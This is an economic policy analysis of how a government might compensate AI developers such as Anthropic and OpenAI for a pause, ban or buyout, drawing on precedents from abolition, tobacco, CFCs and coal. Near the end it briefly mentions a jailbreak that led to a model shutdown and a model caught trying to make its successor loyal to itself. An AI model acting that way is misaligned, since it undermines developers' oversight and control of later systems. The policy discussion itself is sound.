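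If the government banned only one model, customers could move to others. Suppose the model brought in about $34 billion a year, half of Anthropic's revenue. If 60% of those sales moved to the company's other models and a replacement arrived after six months, Anthropic would lose about $7 billion in revenue. The equipment would keep its value, since it could run the replacement.

Banning all frontier development would cost owners far more, even if they could keep selling their existing models. Anthropic's fully diluted value is about 32 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, and OpenAI's is 25 times the lower estimate of its annual revenue. Investors pay such prices because they expect better models and rapid growth. If the ban reduced each company's value to five times its annual revenue, Anthropic and OpenAI would together be worth about $590 billion plus their cash, and their owners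 would have lost about $2.6 trillion.

The equipment would lose much less value, because owners could still use it to run existing models. If a third of it was used for development and that third had no other use, the unrecovered cost would be about $270 billion. In practice it would probably be much lower. Most of the loss from a ban on development would be future profit, so the choice between market value and unrecovered cost matters most for that kind of ban.

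| What the government stops | Main loss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| One model | Sales until a replacement arrives | $7 billion |
| All frontier development | The expected value of future models | $2.6 trillion at market value, or up to $270 billion for equipment |
| All AI computing | The developers' businesses and other companies' equipment | At least $3.8 trillion |

The last figure adds the $560 billion for equipment to the $3.2 trillion net cost of Anthropic and OpenAI. It leaves out chipmakers' lost sales and the value of AI to Google, Meta and thousands of smaller companies.

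### Compared with past rescues and buyouts

The US federal government spent about $7 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, and the country's annual output is about $31 trillion. In 2008 Congress authorised up to $700 billion, about 5% of national output, to rescue the banks.

| Payment | Amount | Share of a year's central government spending | Share of national output |
|---|---|---|---|
| British slaveholders, 1833 | £20 million | 41% | 5% |
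| US bank rescue, authorised in 2008 | $700 billion | 23% | 5% |
| Six-month pause for Anthropic and OpenAI | $54 billion | 1% | 0.2% |
| AI equipment of four companies | $560 billion | 8% | 2% |
| Purchase of Anthropic and OpenAI | $3.5 trillion | 49% | 11% |

The US could easily afford a pause. Relative to national output, refunding the equipment would cost less than half as much as either past payment, while buying the two developers would cost more than twice as much.

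The bank rescue is also a misleading guide to the final cost of a buyout. The Treasury spent less than Congress had allowed, and it recovered most of that money because it bought shares in banks and made loans that the banks later repaid. An AI company that the government bought in order to close would earn nothing. The government could recover only the company's cash and the money from selling its computers, buildings and other assets.

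### Where the money could come from

The government would probably borrow most of the money. At a rate of 4.5%, annual interest would be about $158 billion on $3.5 trillion, or about $25 billion on $560 billion.

Heavy borrowing could also raise the interest rate on the rest of the government's debt. By a common rule of thumb, rates rise by 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points for each percentage point increase in the ratio of debt to national output, so a $3.5 trillion purchase would add 0.2 to 0.3 points. On roughly $30 trillion of existing debt, this would eventually cost another $65 billion to $100 billion a year as the government replaced maturing bonds.

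An AI shutdown could also lower interest rates. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24, and most of them would need to borrow much less if they stopped building data centres. Investors also tend to buy government bonds when markets crash. But a crash would reduce tax revenue just when the government had to pay for the buyout, so the overall effect on its borrowing costs is hard to predict.

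Paying in instalments would ease the strain on the federal budget, but the owners would be accepting a lower price. Ten yearly payments of $350 billion total $3.5 trillion but would be worth about $2.7 trillion today at a 5% discount rate. The owners would also have to trust several future Congresses to keep paying. The government could instead give them bonds, as Britain did for some slaveholders, because bonds would be harder to cancel.

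A levy on cigarette companies funded the tobacco quota buyout because those companies stayed in business. AI companies could not keep paying after a shutdown, so Congress would have to collect the money beforehand. A 5% levy on Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue, at the third-quarter rate, would raise about $5.4 billion a year and take about a century to reach $560 billion. The same levy on the four large companies' 2026 investment would raise about $36 billion a year and take about 15 years, assuming that neither the levy's revenue nor the cost of the buyout grew.

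The government could also reduce the bill by acquiring shares before any emergency. Quartz reported that the Trump administration was discussing stakes in leading AI companies, an idea Sam Altman first proposed to it in 2025. Under that proposal, companies would donate shares to a public fund that paid returns to citizens. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to transfer 50% of the top companies' equity to a public fund, with board seats and voting power for the government. If the government already owned half of Anthropic and OpenAI, it could buy the rest for about $1.7 trillion.

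Public ownership might also make the government less willing to close frontier AI companies. Senator Elizabeth Warren fears that the government would have a strong incentive to rescue companies it partly owned and to be lenient on safety rules. US states had a similar conflict of interest after the 1998 tobacco settlement, because falling cigarette sales reduced their income.

The government could not take control of Anthropic even by buying every publicly traded share, because the seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. The government would need either their agreement or the legal power to force a sale, although most of the money would go to other shareholders.

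### How danger would change the price

A share is worth what investors expect to earn from it, so a likely ban should make it cheaper. Suppose Anthropic would be worth $2.2 trillion if it could operate freely and nothing if the government closed it without compensation. If investors thought there was an 80% chance of closure, they would value it at $440 billion, and the government could buy it for that amount. But if they expected the government to pay $2.2 trillion in compensation, the shares would hardly fall.

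Credible evidence of danger could lower the price even without a ban. Customers might leave, insurers might refuse cover and courts might make the company pay for harm. If the model was so dangerous that the company would soon have had to withdraw it anyway, a government order would cost the owners little. Paying them the price from before anyone knew about the danger would overcompensate them. British slaveholders similarly benefited from an early valuation date.

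Public warnings alone have not kept Anthropic's price down. Investors valued the company at $965 billion shortly before the government forced it to withdraw Fable 5 in June, and at far more by December. On the day its shares began trading, chief executive Dario Amodei mentioned the risk of losing control over AI and promised to pace development, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". The shares opened 34% above the offer price, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Investors may have doubted the danger, or thought Anthropic's sales were growing fast enough to justify the risk.

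A risk of human extinction might lower AI companies' share prices less than a risk of closure. Shareholders could avoid losing money in a government closure of Anthropic by investing elsewhere, but no other investment would leave them better off if AI killed everyone. Even investors who take the extinction risk seriously therefore have little financial reason to sell, so a high share price is weak evidence that AI is safe.

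People also disagree about how dangerous AI is, and those who worry most may already have sold their shares. The remaining owners would then be the hardest to persuade that a low offer was fair. The government could try to persuade them by publishing its evidence of the danger, which might save it hundreds of billions of dollars. But if the evidence explained how to misuse a model, publishing it before the model was offline could help someone cause the disaster the government was trying to prevent.

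## Who an AI buyout would not reach

If the US government bought Anthropic and OpenAI for $3.5 trillion, it would get only what those two companies own. Developers abroad could continue their work, and anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model (one whose trained weights are public) could keep using it. A stolen copy of a closed model would work as well as the original. Many of the people who would lose from the withdrawal, such as customers and workers, own nothing the government could buy.

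### Developers abroad

A US payment does not bind a Chinese or French company, and it makes staying in business more profitable for that company. A foreign developer that took over a quarter of Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales would gain about $27 billion a year, and would then ask for much more to close. It could also hire researchers whose employers had just shut down.

The United States could offer to pay foreign developers too, but their governments might not let them accept. A government that sees AI as a source of military power may refuse at any price, and American voters would probably object to sending billions of dollars to Chinese companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that wants to halt work on AI far more capable than people, expects companies in countries that have not joined such a halt to lobby their governments to stay out.

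### Paying foreign factories to stop making CFCs

One strong precedent for paying producers abroad is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which set out to end the use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs then used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. When richer countries shut their plants in 1996, China became the largest producer, according to Pick-upau, a Brazilian environmental group. By 1997 China made about a third of the world's ozone-destroying chemicals.

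The treaty gave developing countries until 1999 to start cutting back on CFCs, and richer countries paid into a Multilateral Fund to help them. In 1999 the fund approved $150 million to close every CFC plant in China over ten years, the environmental news site edie reported. China closed its last six plants on 1 July 2007, two and a half years early, according to the World Bank (2014), which helped run the project. Pick-upau reports instead that five of the six closed and some production continued for asthma inhalers.

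A later deal covers HCFCs, which replaced CFCs in many uses but also damage the ozone layer. It offers China up to $385 million to end production by 2030, according to ACHR News' *Agreement Will Eliminate China's Production of HCFCs* (2013). The terms avoid several weaknesses of fishing buybacks. China must retire idle capacity as well as working plants, and owners must dismantle their production lines. Plants that take the money can't switch to making HCFCs as a raw material for other chemicals, a use the treaty doesn't control.

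The fund also withholds money until it has evidence of results. Under one of its HCFC agreements, published by UNEP, the UN's environment agency, a country must have an enforceable system of licences and quotas before it can collect an instalment. If the plan involves converting factories, the country must also submit a report verifying a random sample of at least 5% of the production lines converted that year. In China, the World Bank independently verified the HCFC cuts it had helped to fund, according to its *China HCFC Phaseout Project Stage II* (2018).

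Even so, some producers cheated. After 2012, scientists noticed that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than expected, and they traced much of the new pollution to eastern China, where manufacturers were using illegally produced CFC-11 to make insulating foam. The fund had paid the known producers to close, but those payments gave nobody else a reason to stay out of the business. China cracked down and emissions fell, but in 2023 and 2024 rising levels of two other controlled gases led to new suspicions.

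Air samples, rather than factory inspections, revealed the illegal CFC-11. In July 2026 the Multilateral Fund set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects to improve regional monitoring of the atmosphere, according to its *Landmark decisions define 98th meeting*. A secret AI model gives off no distinctive gas that scientists in another country could measure. A large data centre is visible by satellite and uses a lot of power, but a small one is much easier to hide.

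The ozone case shows that foreign producers will sometimes accept money to close, and even close early. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because chemical companies could sell substitutes and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The sums were also small. The Multilateral Fund has given out $4.5 billion across 144 countries, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*, and that is little more than a thousandth of the price of Anthropic and OpenAI. The payments have also gone on for decades, and in July 2026 delegates were discussing how much the fund would need for 2027–2029 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026).

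### Copies that nobody can buy back

Every download of an open-weight model is a complete working copy. A government could buy the developer and prevent its next release, but the existing copies would remain on other people's computers. Paying people to delete them would not help much. Unlike a fishing boat that a government pays to scrap, a model can be easily duplicated, so anyone could be paid to delete one copy and keep another.

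Open-weight models also limit how much time a buyout of closed developers could gain. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. If every closed developer stopped and open developers continued at the same pace, open models would match the withdrawn ones in four to seven months.

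| Pace of open developers after the buyout | Months to catch up from 4 months behind | Months to catch up from 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Half as fast | 8 | 14 |
| Unchanged | 4 | 7 |
| 50% faster | 2.7 | 4.7 |

Open developers might slow down, because they learn from closed models' answers and closed companies' published research. They might also speed up as customers, investors and staff moved to them. Test scores are also an imperfect guide, since a model can do well on familiar tests and worse in ordinary use.

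If the pace of progress did not change, the buyout would leave the most capable available AI four to seven months behind where it would otherwise have been. Buying out Anthropic and OpenAI for $3.5 trillion would cost $500–875 billion per month of delay, and that assumes Google and the other closed developers stopped without compensation. A delay of a few months could still be valuable if it let hospitals and power companies fix a dangerous software flaw, but it would be poor value if researchers needed ten years to make the technology safe.

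### Restarting or stealing a closed model

A developer that shuts down can hand over its offices and computers and still be able to restart if it keeps a copy of its model. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the day after the US government lifted its controls.

The government could require the developer to delete the weights, but it would be hard to prove that no copy remained in a backup, with a cloud company or with an employee. Officials might also want to keep a copy to study the danger or for military use. Paying in instalments, as the Multilateral Fund does, would give the former owner a reason to keep the model shut down and to help guard any remaining copies.

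Paying for a buyout in instalments would not deter a thief. Someone who steals a model copies it, so the owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. The risk of theft could grow after a buyout, because security staff would be leaving just as the end of legal sales made a stolen copy more valuable. Part of the buyout money would therefore have to pay for guarding the model's weights or supervising their deletion.

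Researchers would also still know how to build another model. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical. Paying all 5,000 of them $1 million a year to do other work would cost $5 billion a year, far less than buying their employers. One precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. MIRI proposes funded jobs in safer research for former AI developers, partly to make it more expensive for other countries to hire them. But some developers would refuse, and a few of them might be enough to help a rival.

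### Users, dependent businesses and workers

Users' losses would be large in total but small for each person. If 100 million people each lost $60 worth of help with their work or studies, the total would be $6 billion. Checking each claim at $30 would add $3 billion, and many people wouldn't bother to apply. People who used a free service would have no bill to show what it was worth to them.

A business that had built its product on a model might lose millions if the model were shut down, but it would have trouble proving how much. It would have to show that it would have stayed profitable, that no other model could do the job, and that the shutdown had caused its losses. Legion LegalTech would have faced the same difficulty if it had claimed compensation for the Fable 5 shutdown.

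How much employees received for their shares would depend on how the government measured the loss. If it bought the company at market value, they would receive the same price per share as other investors. If it paid only the unrecovered cost of equipment, their shares might be worth very little. In early December, shares promised to employees and other unissued shares accounted for about $570 billion of Anthropic's fully diluted value. A buyout that covered only issued shares would therefore save a great deal of money, but it would anger many of the staff.

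Other workers would be harder to identify. Electricians building data centres would lose contracts, and companies that relied on AI might lay people off. But translators and junior programmers might gain work they had been losing to AI. A government can't easily tell which layoffs the withdrawal caused, and it wouldn't ask the workers who gained to compensate those who lost.

Earlier buyouts left out or underpaid similar groups.

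| Case | Who received most of the money | Who received less or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| British abolition | Slaveholders and their creditors | Enslaved people, who received nothing |
| US tobacco buyout | Owners of quotas | Tenants, who received less than half as much per pound |
| Fishing buybacks | Boat and licence owners | Crew, who usually received nothing |
| Danish mink cull | Farmers | Dependent businesses, which received almost a third of the main scheme |

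Most of the owners could prove their losses with a deed, a licence or a quota, but a deckhand had only a job. The enslaved people had by far the strongest moral claim but no legal one. Denmark treated its mink farmers' suppliers better, but it had to deal with only about 1,000 farms and a fairly small group of specialised businesses. An AI withdrawal could affect customers in almost every industry.

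A government could still help some of these people without assessing every loss. It could refund prepaid subscriptions, give hospitals and other essential services grants to replace what they lost, and extend unemployment pay. Keeping older, safer models available, as Anthropic did during the Fable 5 shutdown, might help users more than cash would.

### Controlling the chips

Governments could also stop some of these developers without paying them, by controlling the chips they need. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, drafts a treaty based on such controls. The treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training new models with more than a set amount of computing power and restrict research that makes training more efficient.

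Owners would have to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would start with the largest data centres, which hold most of the chips. They would aim to reach those with more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those with more than 1,000 by day 10 and those with more than 100 by day 100. Finding the rest would take up to two years.

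These controls could reach a foreign company that refused to sell. American companies design most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for producing them. MIRI therefore argues that the agreement could work even if some countries stayed out, because they couldn't get enough chips to train frontier models and their existing chips would wear out. The same controls would prevent new open-weight models and make it hard to restart a closed model on a large scale.

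The argument is strong for countries with few chips, but it depends on China joining. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, the next country might catch up in a couple of years. China is developing its own chip industry, and smugglers have probably brought 100,000 to 1 million H100 chips into the country.

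The draft would do little about models that people have already downloaded. It mostly lets them keep running existing models and bans only large-scale further training. Sixteen H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, so someone could run a very capable open-weight model outside a monitored facility. If that model were the reason for an emergency withdrawal, the limit on unmonitored chips would have to be much lower, and inspectors would have to find far smaller groups of chips.

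The limit would also weaken if research continued. A set of 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the amount of training that the draft prohibits. But better methods have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about a week. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as chips, although research is harder to monitor.

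MIRI's *Summary* outlines each of the draft's 15 articles, and none provides compensation for companies or workers. In their notes, Scher and colleagues mention that the US government could use its power of eminent domain to force owners to sell their chips. But they expect most owners to keep their chips and use them under supervision. An appendix suggests that governments could buy chips from willing owners or offer them cheap electricity in return for moving their chips to monitored sites.

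Scher and colleagues rate such payments as very useful for finding groups of 16 to 100 chips, but don't count on them for data centres with 10,000 or more. Under this plan, the money would go mainly to small owners, such as university laboratories, whose chips are hard to find. The largest companies could keep earning from their existing models, but would receive nothing for the future models they could no longer build. Those future models account for most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's market value, so both companies would have a strong reason to fight the agreement.

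## Whether a promise of payment would win consent to an AI withdrawal

Nobody has yet offered AI developers money to stop, so there is no direct evidence of how they would respond. Voters and workers in coal regions have received such offers, so there is better evidence about them. Their responses are relevant because an AI withdrawal would need political support as well as the owners' cooperation.

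### Spain's coal towns

In October 2018, after six weeks of talks, Spain's Socialist government agreed with unions and mining companies to close 28 coal mines by the end of 2019. It promised €250 million by 2027 for about 1,700 workers and their towns. Miners over 48, or with 25 years' service, could retire early. Younger miners would get €10,000, plus 35 days' pay for each year worked, and retraining. The towns would get money for new businesses and environmental restoration.

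Six months after the agreement, the Socialists, who were closing the mines, gained votes in mining areas. Between the 2016 and 2019 elections, their share of the vote rose about 1.8 percentage points more in 108 mining municipalities than in 416 others in the same three provinces. Mining towns already leaned towards the Socialists, but the gap between the two groups of municipalities had been steady since 2008, so the agreement probably caused the extra rise.

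The gain was no larger in towns with more miners, so payments to individuals don't seem to explain it. It was larger in Asturias, where about 31% of mining workers belonged to a union, compared with about 20% in the other two provinces. The unions had helped negotiate the deal and held local meetings to explain it. But Asturias may also differ from those provinces in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the unions persuaded people.

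The Spanish mines were also in decline and depended on subsidies. EU rules required uncompetitive mines that received subsidies to close by the end of 2018, so miners could hardly expect to keep their jobs for long. AI developers' sales, by contrast, are growing quickly.

### How voters would spend the money

In *Combining climate economic and social policy builds public support for climate action*, Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020) showed 2,476 Americans different packages of climate policies. Packages that included retraining for fossil fuel workers won more support. Gaikwad, Genovese and Tingley (2022) reanalysed the data in *Creating Climate Coalitions* and found this effect in the main coal states and in Louisiana and Alaska, but not in Texas.

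Gaikwad and colleagues also ran their own surveys in the United States and India, with extra samples from coal regions. They asked people to imagine a policy that raised energy bills and put fossil fuel workers out of a job, then to divide the policy's revenue among four uses. The shares below are for the middle of three price rises, $64 a month in the United States.

| Share of the money for fossil fuel workers | General public | Coal regions |
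|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 35% |
| India | 26% | 32% |

In both countries, the general public gave the largest share, 34%, to green energy. People in American coal regions tended to prefer payments to whole communities over payments to individuals. Even among households there with a fossil fuel worker, 52% preferred community payments, compared with 37% of such households in the national sample.

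These answers show how people would spend the money once a policy existed, not whether the money would make them accept it. In a separate American survey, Gaikwad and colleagues asked whether people would pay $64 a month for a policy that spent the money on one of the four uses. Paying displaced workers came third, behind green energy and equal rebates for everyone.

The surveys suggest that the public would accept some help for people who lose their jobs in an AI withdrawal, but they did not cover payments to shareholders. A community payment would also be harder to design for AI. A data-centre town might resemble a coal town, but most users and many affected workers are spread across the country.

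### Why people doubt the promise

In *Asking People, Communities, and Companies*, a chapter of their book on the energy transition, Gazmararian and Tingley report that 71% of Americans were unsure the government would stick to a promised investment in their community. Local officials and people in fossil fuel regions were more doubtful still. The book argues that they have good reason, because policymakers have often failed to deliver such help in the past, according to Hopkins and Sigler (2024), in *Can Credibility Overcome Elite Polarization?*

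Changes of government are one reason policies don't last. President Obama announced limits on power station emissions in 2015, and President Trump began to scrap them two years later. A new president could drop a promise to compensate AI companies just as quickly if it rested only on a predecessor's word.

In survey experiments reported in *Embedded Liberalism from the Ground Up* (Gazmararian and Tingley, 2022), Americans were more willing to accept an environmental policy that would eliminate local jobs when the compensation was credible. They were also more willing to retrain for clean energy work if the government had bound itself to invest locally. These choices were hypothetical, and an AI company with lawyers and lobbyists may judge a promise differently from a survey respondent. But the company would have the same reason to prefer compensation written into law over a promise made in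 a speech.

### What would move a founder

Suppose a founder owns 1% of a company worth $2 trillion, a stake worth $20 billion. The founder thinks the company is equally likely to be worth $20 trillion in ten years or to fail. At a discount rate of 8%, the stake is worth about $46 billion to the founder today. Even an offer 30% above the market price would bring only $26 billion.

A threat of closure could do more to persuade the founder than a higher offer. If the founder expects a 60% chance that the government will close the company without paying, keeping the stake is worth only about $18.5 billion, and an offer of $20 billion becomes attractive. But the founder has to believe the threat. The border states turned down Lincoln's offer of compensation because many of their politicians thought they could keep slavery.

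Disagreement about the future could also help the founder and the government reach a deal. A founder who thinks researchers will soon make the technology safe would value a guaranteed right to restart once it passes agreed tests. A government that expects the danger to last would think it was giving up little by granting that right. But the company would have a reason to lobby for easy tests, and somebody would have to guard its model in the meantime.

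Some people in the industry may need less persuading. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They did not ask for an immediate halt, and employees don't control their companies. But a developer that fears falling behind loses much less if its rivals have to stop too, so a rule covering all developers should need less compensation than a deal with one company.

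### What would move an investor or a government

Investors who mainly want their money back should be easier to satisfy, but they paid very different prices. Refunding Anthropic's $83 offer price would leave someone who bought at the November low with a 12% profit and someone who bought at the December record with a 32% loss. Lenders and landlords have simpler claims, and they would have little reason to oppose a pause if the government covered interest and rent while it lasted.

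Paying American companies does not address the fear that China will overtake them. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, puts the American lead at about four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies learn from American models and methods. MIRI estimated six months. A president who believes either figure might accept a short pause but would want a way out of a longer one.

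The AI Futures Project suggests the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. That option might persuade the government to accept a pause, but it would also give companies a reason to exaggerate Chinese progress. A permanent exit would need China to stop as well, with inspections both governments trusted.

### A formula and a tribunal, agreed in advance

Congress could pass a law that sets a formula for compensation and creates a tribunal to settle disputes. For a pause, the formula could cover wages, rent and interest that a company can't avoid. Suppose a developer's bills come to $3 billion a month and it can cut $1 billion of them. The government could pay $1.5 billion of the remaining $2 billion immediately, based on accounts from before the emergency, and let the tribunal decide how much of the other $500 million the government owes.

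Paying this way would be quick because nobody would have to forecast the company's profits first. Washington's commissioners settled claims for freed slaves within about a year because Congress had already fixed the limits on compensation, while Germany's nuclear companies waited a decade to be paid.

Congress could approve the money permanently, as it already does for most court judgments against the federal government. Owners would then not need a new budget vote to be paid. But a later Congress could repeal the law before an emergency, so owners could never fully rely on the promise.

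A fixed formula also leaves an owner little to gain by holding out, because the payment is the same whether the owner agrees or resists. The law could add a small bonus for owners who switch off their systems within hours, similar to the bonus Denmark offered its mink farmers. Companies would still lobby over the formula when Congress wrote it, but Congress would have months to consider their demands.

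The main risk is that a generous compensation formula would encourage developers to build more, though Congress could limit this with a cut-off date. If the withdrawal were permanent, the choice of formula could also change the total cost by trillions of dollars.

### A pool funded by the industry

A levy would collect money from developers before an emergency and set it aside for compensation. At 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales, it would raise money far too slowly to pay for a permanent withdrawal.

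After about five years, the same levy could pay for a six-month pause if the companies could avoid a third of their costs during the pause. The government could also lend the pool the money and collect the levy once sales resumed. The industry as a whole would then pay for its own compensation, but each company would have cash when it needed it.

A pool would work best if the government banned only one company's model. Customers would move to rivals, which would pay more through the levy as their sales rose and so help compensate the banned model's owner.

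Owners could trust money already in the pool more than a promise of future spending, provided the law kept politicians from using it for something else. American states used much of their tobacco settlement money to fill budget gaps.

### A public shareholding acquired first

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. It would tax the largest AI companies once, in newly issued shares, and put the shares in a public fund. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to give the fund half. Existing owners would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company as before.

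In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors who designed the tax, estimate the fund's stake at $7 trillion. A stake of that size would halve the cost of a later buyout.

*Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy written before Sanders introduced the bill, argued that the plan was a taking. It noted that the Supreme Court had found a taking even when New York made a building's owner give up a small part of the roof for a cable box. It also argued that if calling a seizure a tax made it lawful, the government could take half of anyone's house the same way.

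Bearer-Friend and Polcz note that governments can collect taxes in things other than cash. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore oyster beds. This answers the objection that a tax must be paid in money. It is a weaker answer to the objection about control, because Maryland got no say in running the oyster companies, while Sanders's fund would get seats on AI companies' boards. The AI companies would almost certainly sue, so the government could not rely on the shares in an emergency until the courts had ruled.

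A voluntary transfer would avoid most of that legal risk. Sam Altman has proposed one, and told Sanders he agreed in principle with some public ownership, but not 50%. Semafor reported in June that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put shares into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a national fund. No decision had been made, and Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic.

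Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect a voluntary deal to give the government non-voting shares or a revenue-sharing contract that a later administration could cancel. Such a stake would reduce the cost of a buyout but would not let the government stop development. Companies could also ask for lighter regulation in return.

Public ownership might turn voters against a withdrawal. Trump said that if Americans shared in AI's success, "they're going to like it better" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). A half stake in Anthropic and OpenAI would be worth about $13,000 per American household. If the government closed both companies, it would wipe out that money, and people who had never owned a share would have a reason to object.

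### Halting development but not sales

The AI Futures Project proposes ways to slow AI development while companies keep selling their existing models. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies must use all their computing power to serve customers. A looser rule would reserve at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable.

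Another option would let companies use AI models to help with AI research only if the models finished training at least nine months earlier. The most ambitious option would cap the danger each company poses, as estimated by outside assessors, at a level such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. The AI Futures Project admits that this is far higher than aviation standards allow. It also warns that companies would put pressure on the assessors.

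The AI Futures Project thinks the government could order a pause with almost no preparation. Auditors inside the companies would check how each company used its computers, including whether its supposed customers were secretly producing training data for it. Taxpayers would pay little, because companies would earn their own compensation by selling existing models. The companies would not have to trust the government to pay them, and there would be less to bargain over because the same rule would apply to everyone.

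But continued sales are worth less the longer development stops. If open-weight developers kept working, they could catch up within months, and customers could get something as good for much less. Owners would also fight a permanent ban on development, because it would destroy most of their companies' market value.

### A pause or a permanent exit

| Design | Speed | Credibility | Cost to taxpayers | Resistance to bargaining |
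|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula and tribunal | Fast once the law exists | Fairly high with permanent funding | Modest for a pause, high for an exit | High |
| Industry pool | Years to fill | High for money already collected | Low | High with a fixed formula |
| Public shareholding | Years to acquire | Higher under a law than a voluntary deal | Low if the courts allow the tax | Low for a voluntary deal |
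| Continued sales | Almost immediate | High, since companies earn the money | Low | Fairly high |

For a pause of a few months, the best starting point is to let companies keep selling, with a formula ready to cover their bills if sales have to stop. An industry pool could provide some of the cash. Buying shares would make little sense because the companies would still exist after the pause.

A permanent exit needs the formula most, because the companies would have no future sales. The government could withhold some of the money until inspectors had confirmed the closure. A public shareholding could reduce the cost, but only if the government had acquired it years earlier and was still willing to close companies it partly owned. None of these designs is likely to satisfy a founder who expects a fortune, so a permanent exit would also need legal power to force the last owner to stop.

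### When the models on sale are the danger

A rule that stopped Anthropic from training new models but let it keep selling Fable 5 would have done nothing about the jailbreak that led to the June shutdown. The AI Futures Project accepts this limit, and says that a company that catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself should take that model out of use until the company has good safeguards.

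A government could still let companies sell older models it considers safe, as happened in June. This works only if those models lack the dangerous ability. Anthropic reported that older models could do what the jailbreak got Fable 5 to do. If so, and if that ability had been a grave danger, the government would have had to withdraw the older models too.

If every capable model had to go offline, companies would lose their income at once. The government would need a formula for cash payments already in law, because it could not wait for Congress to agree on one while the models were still running.
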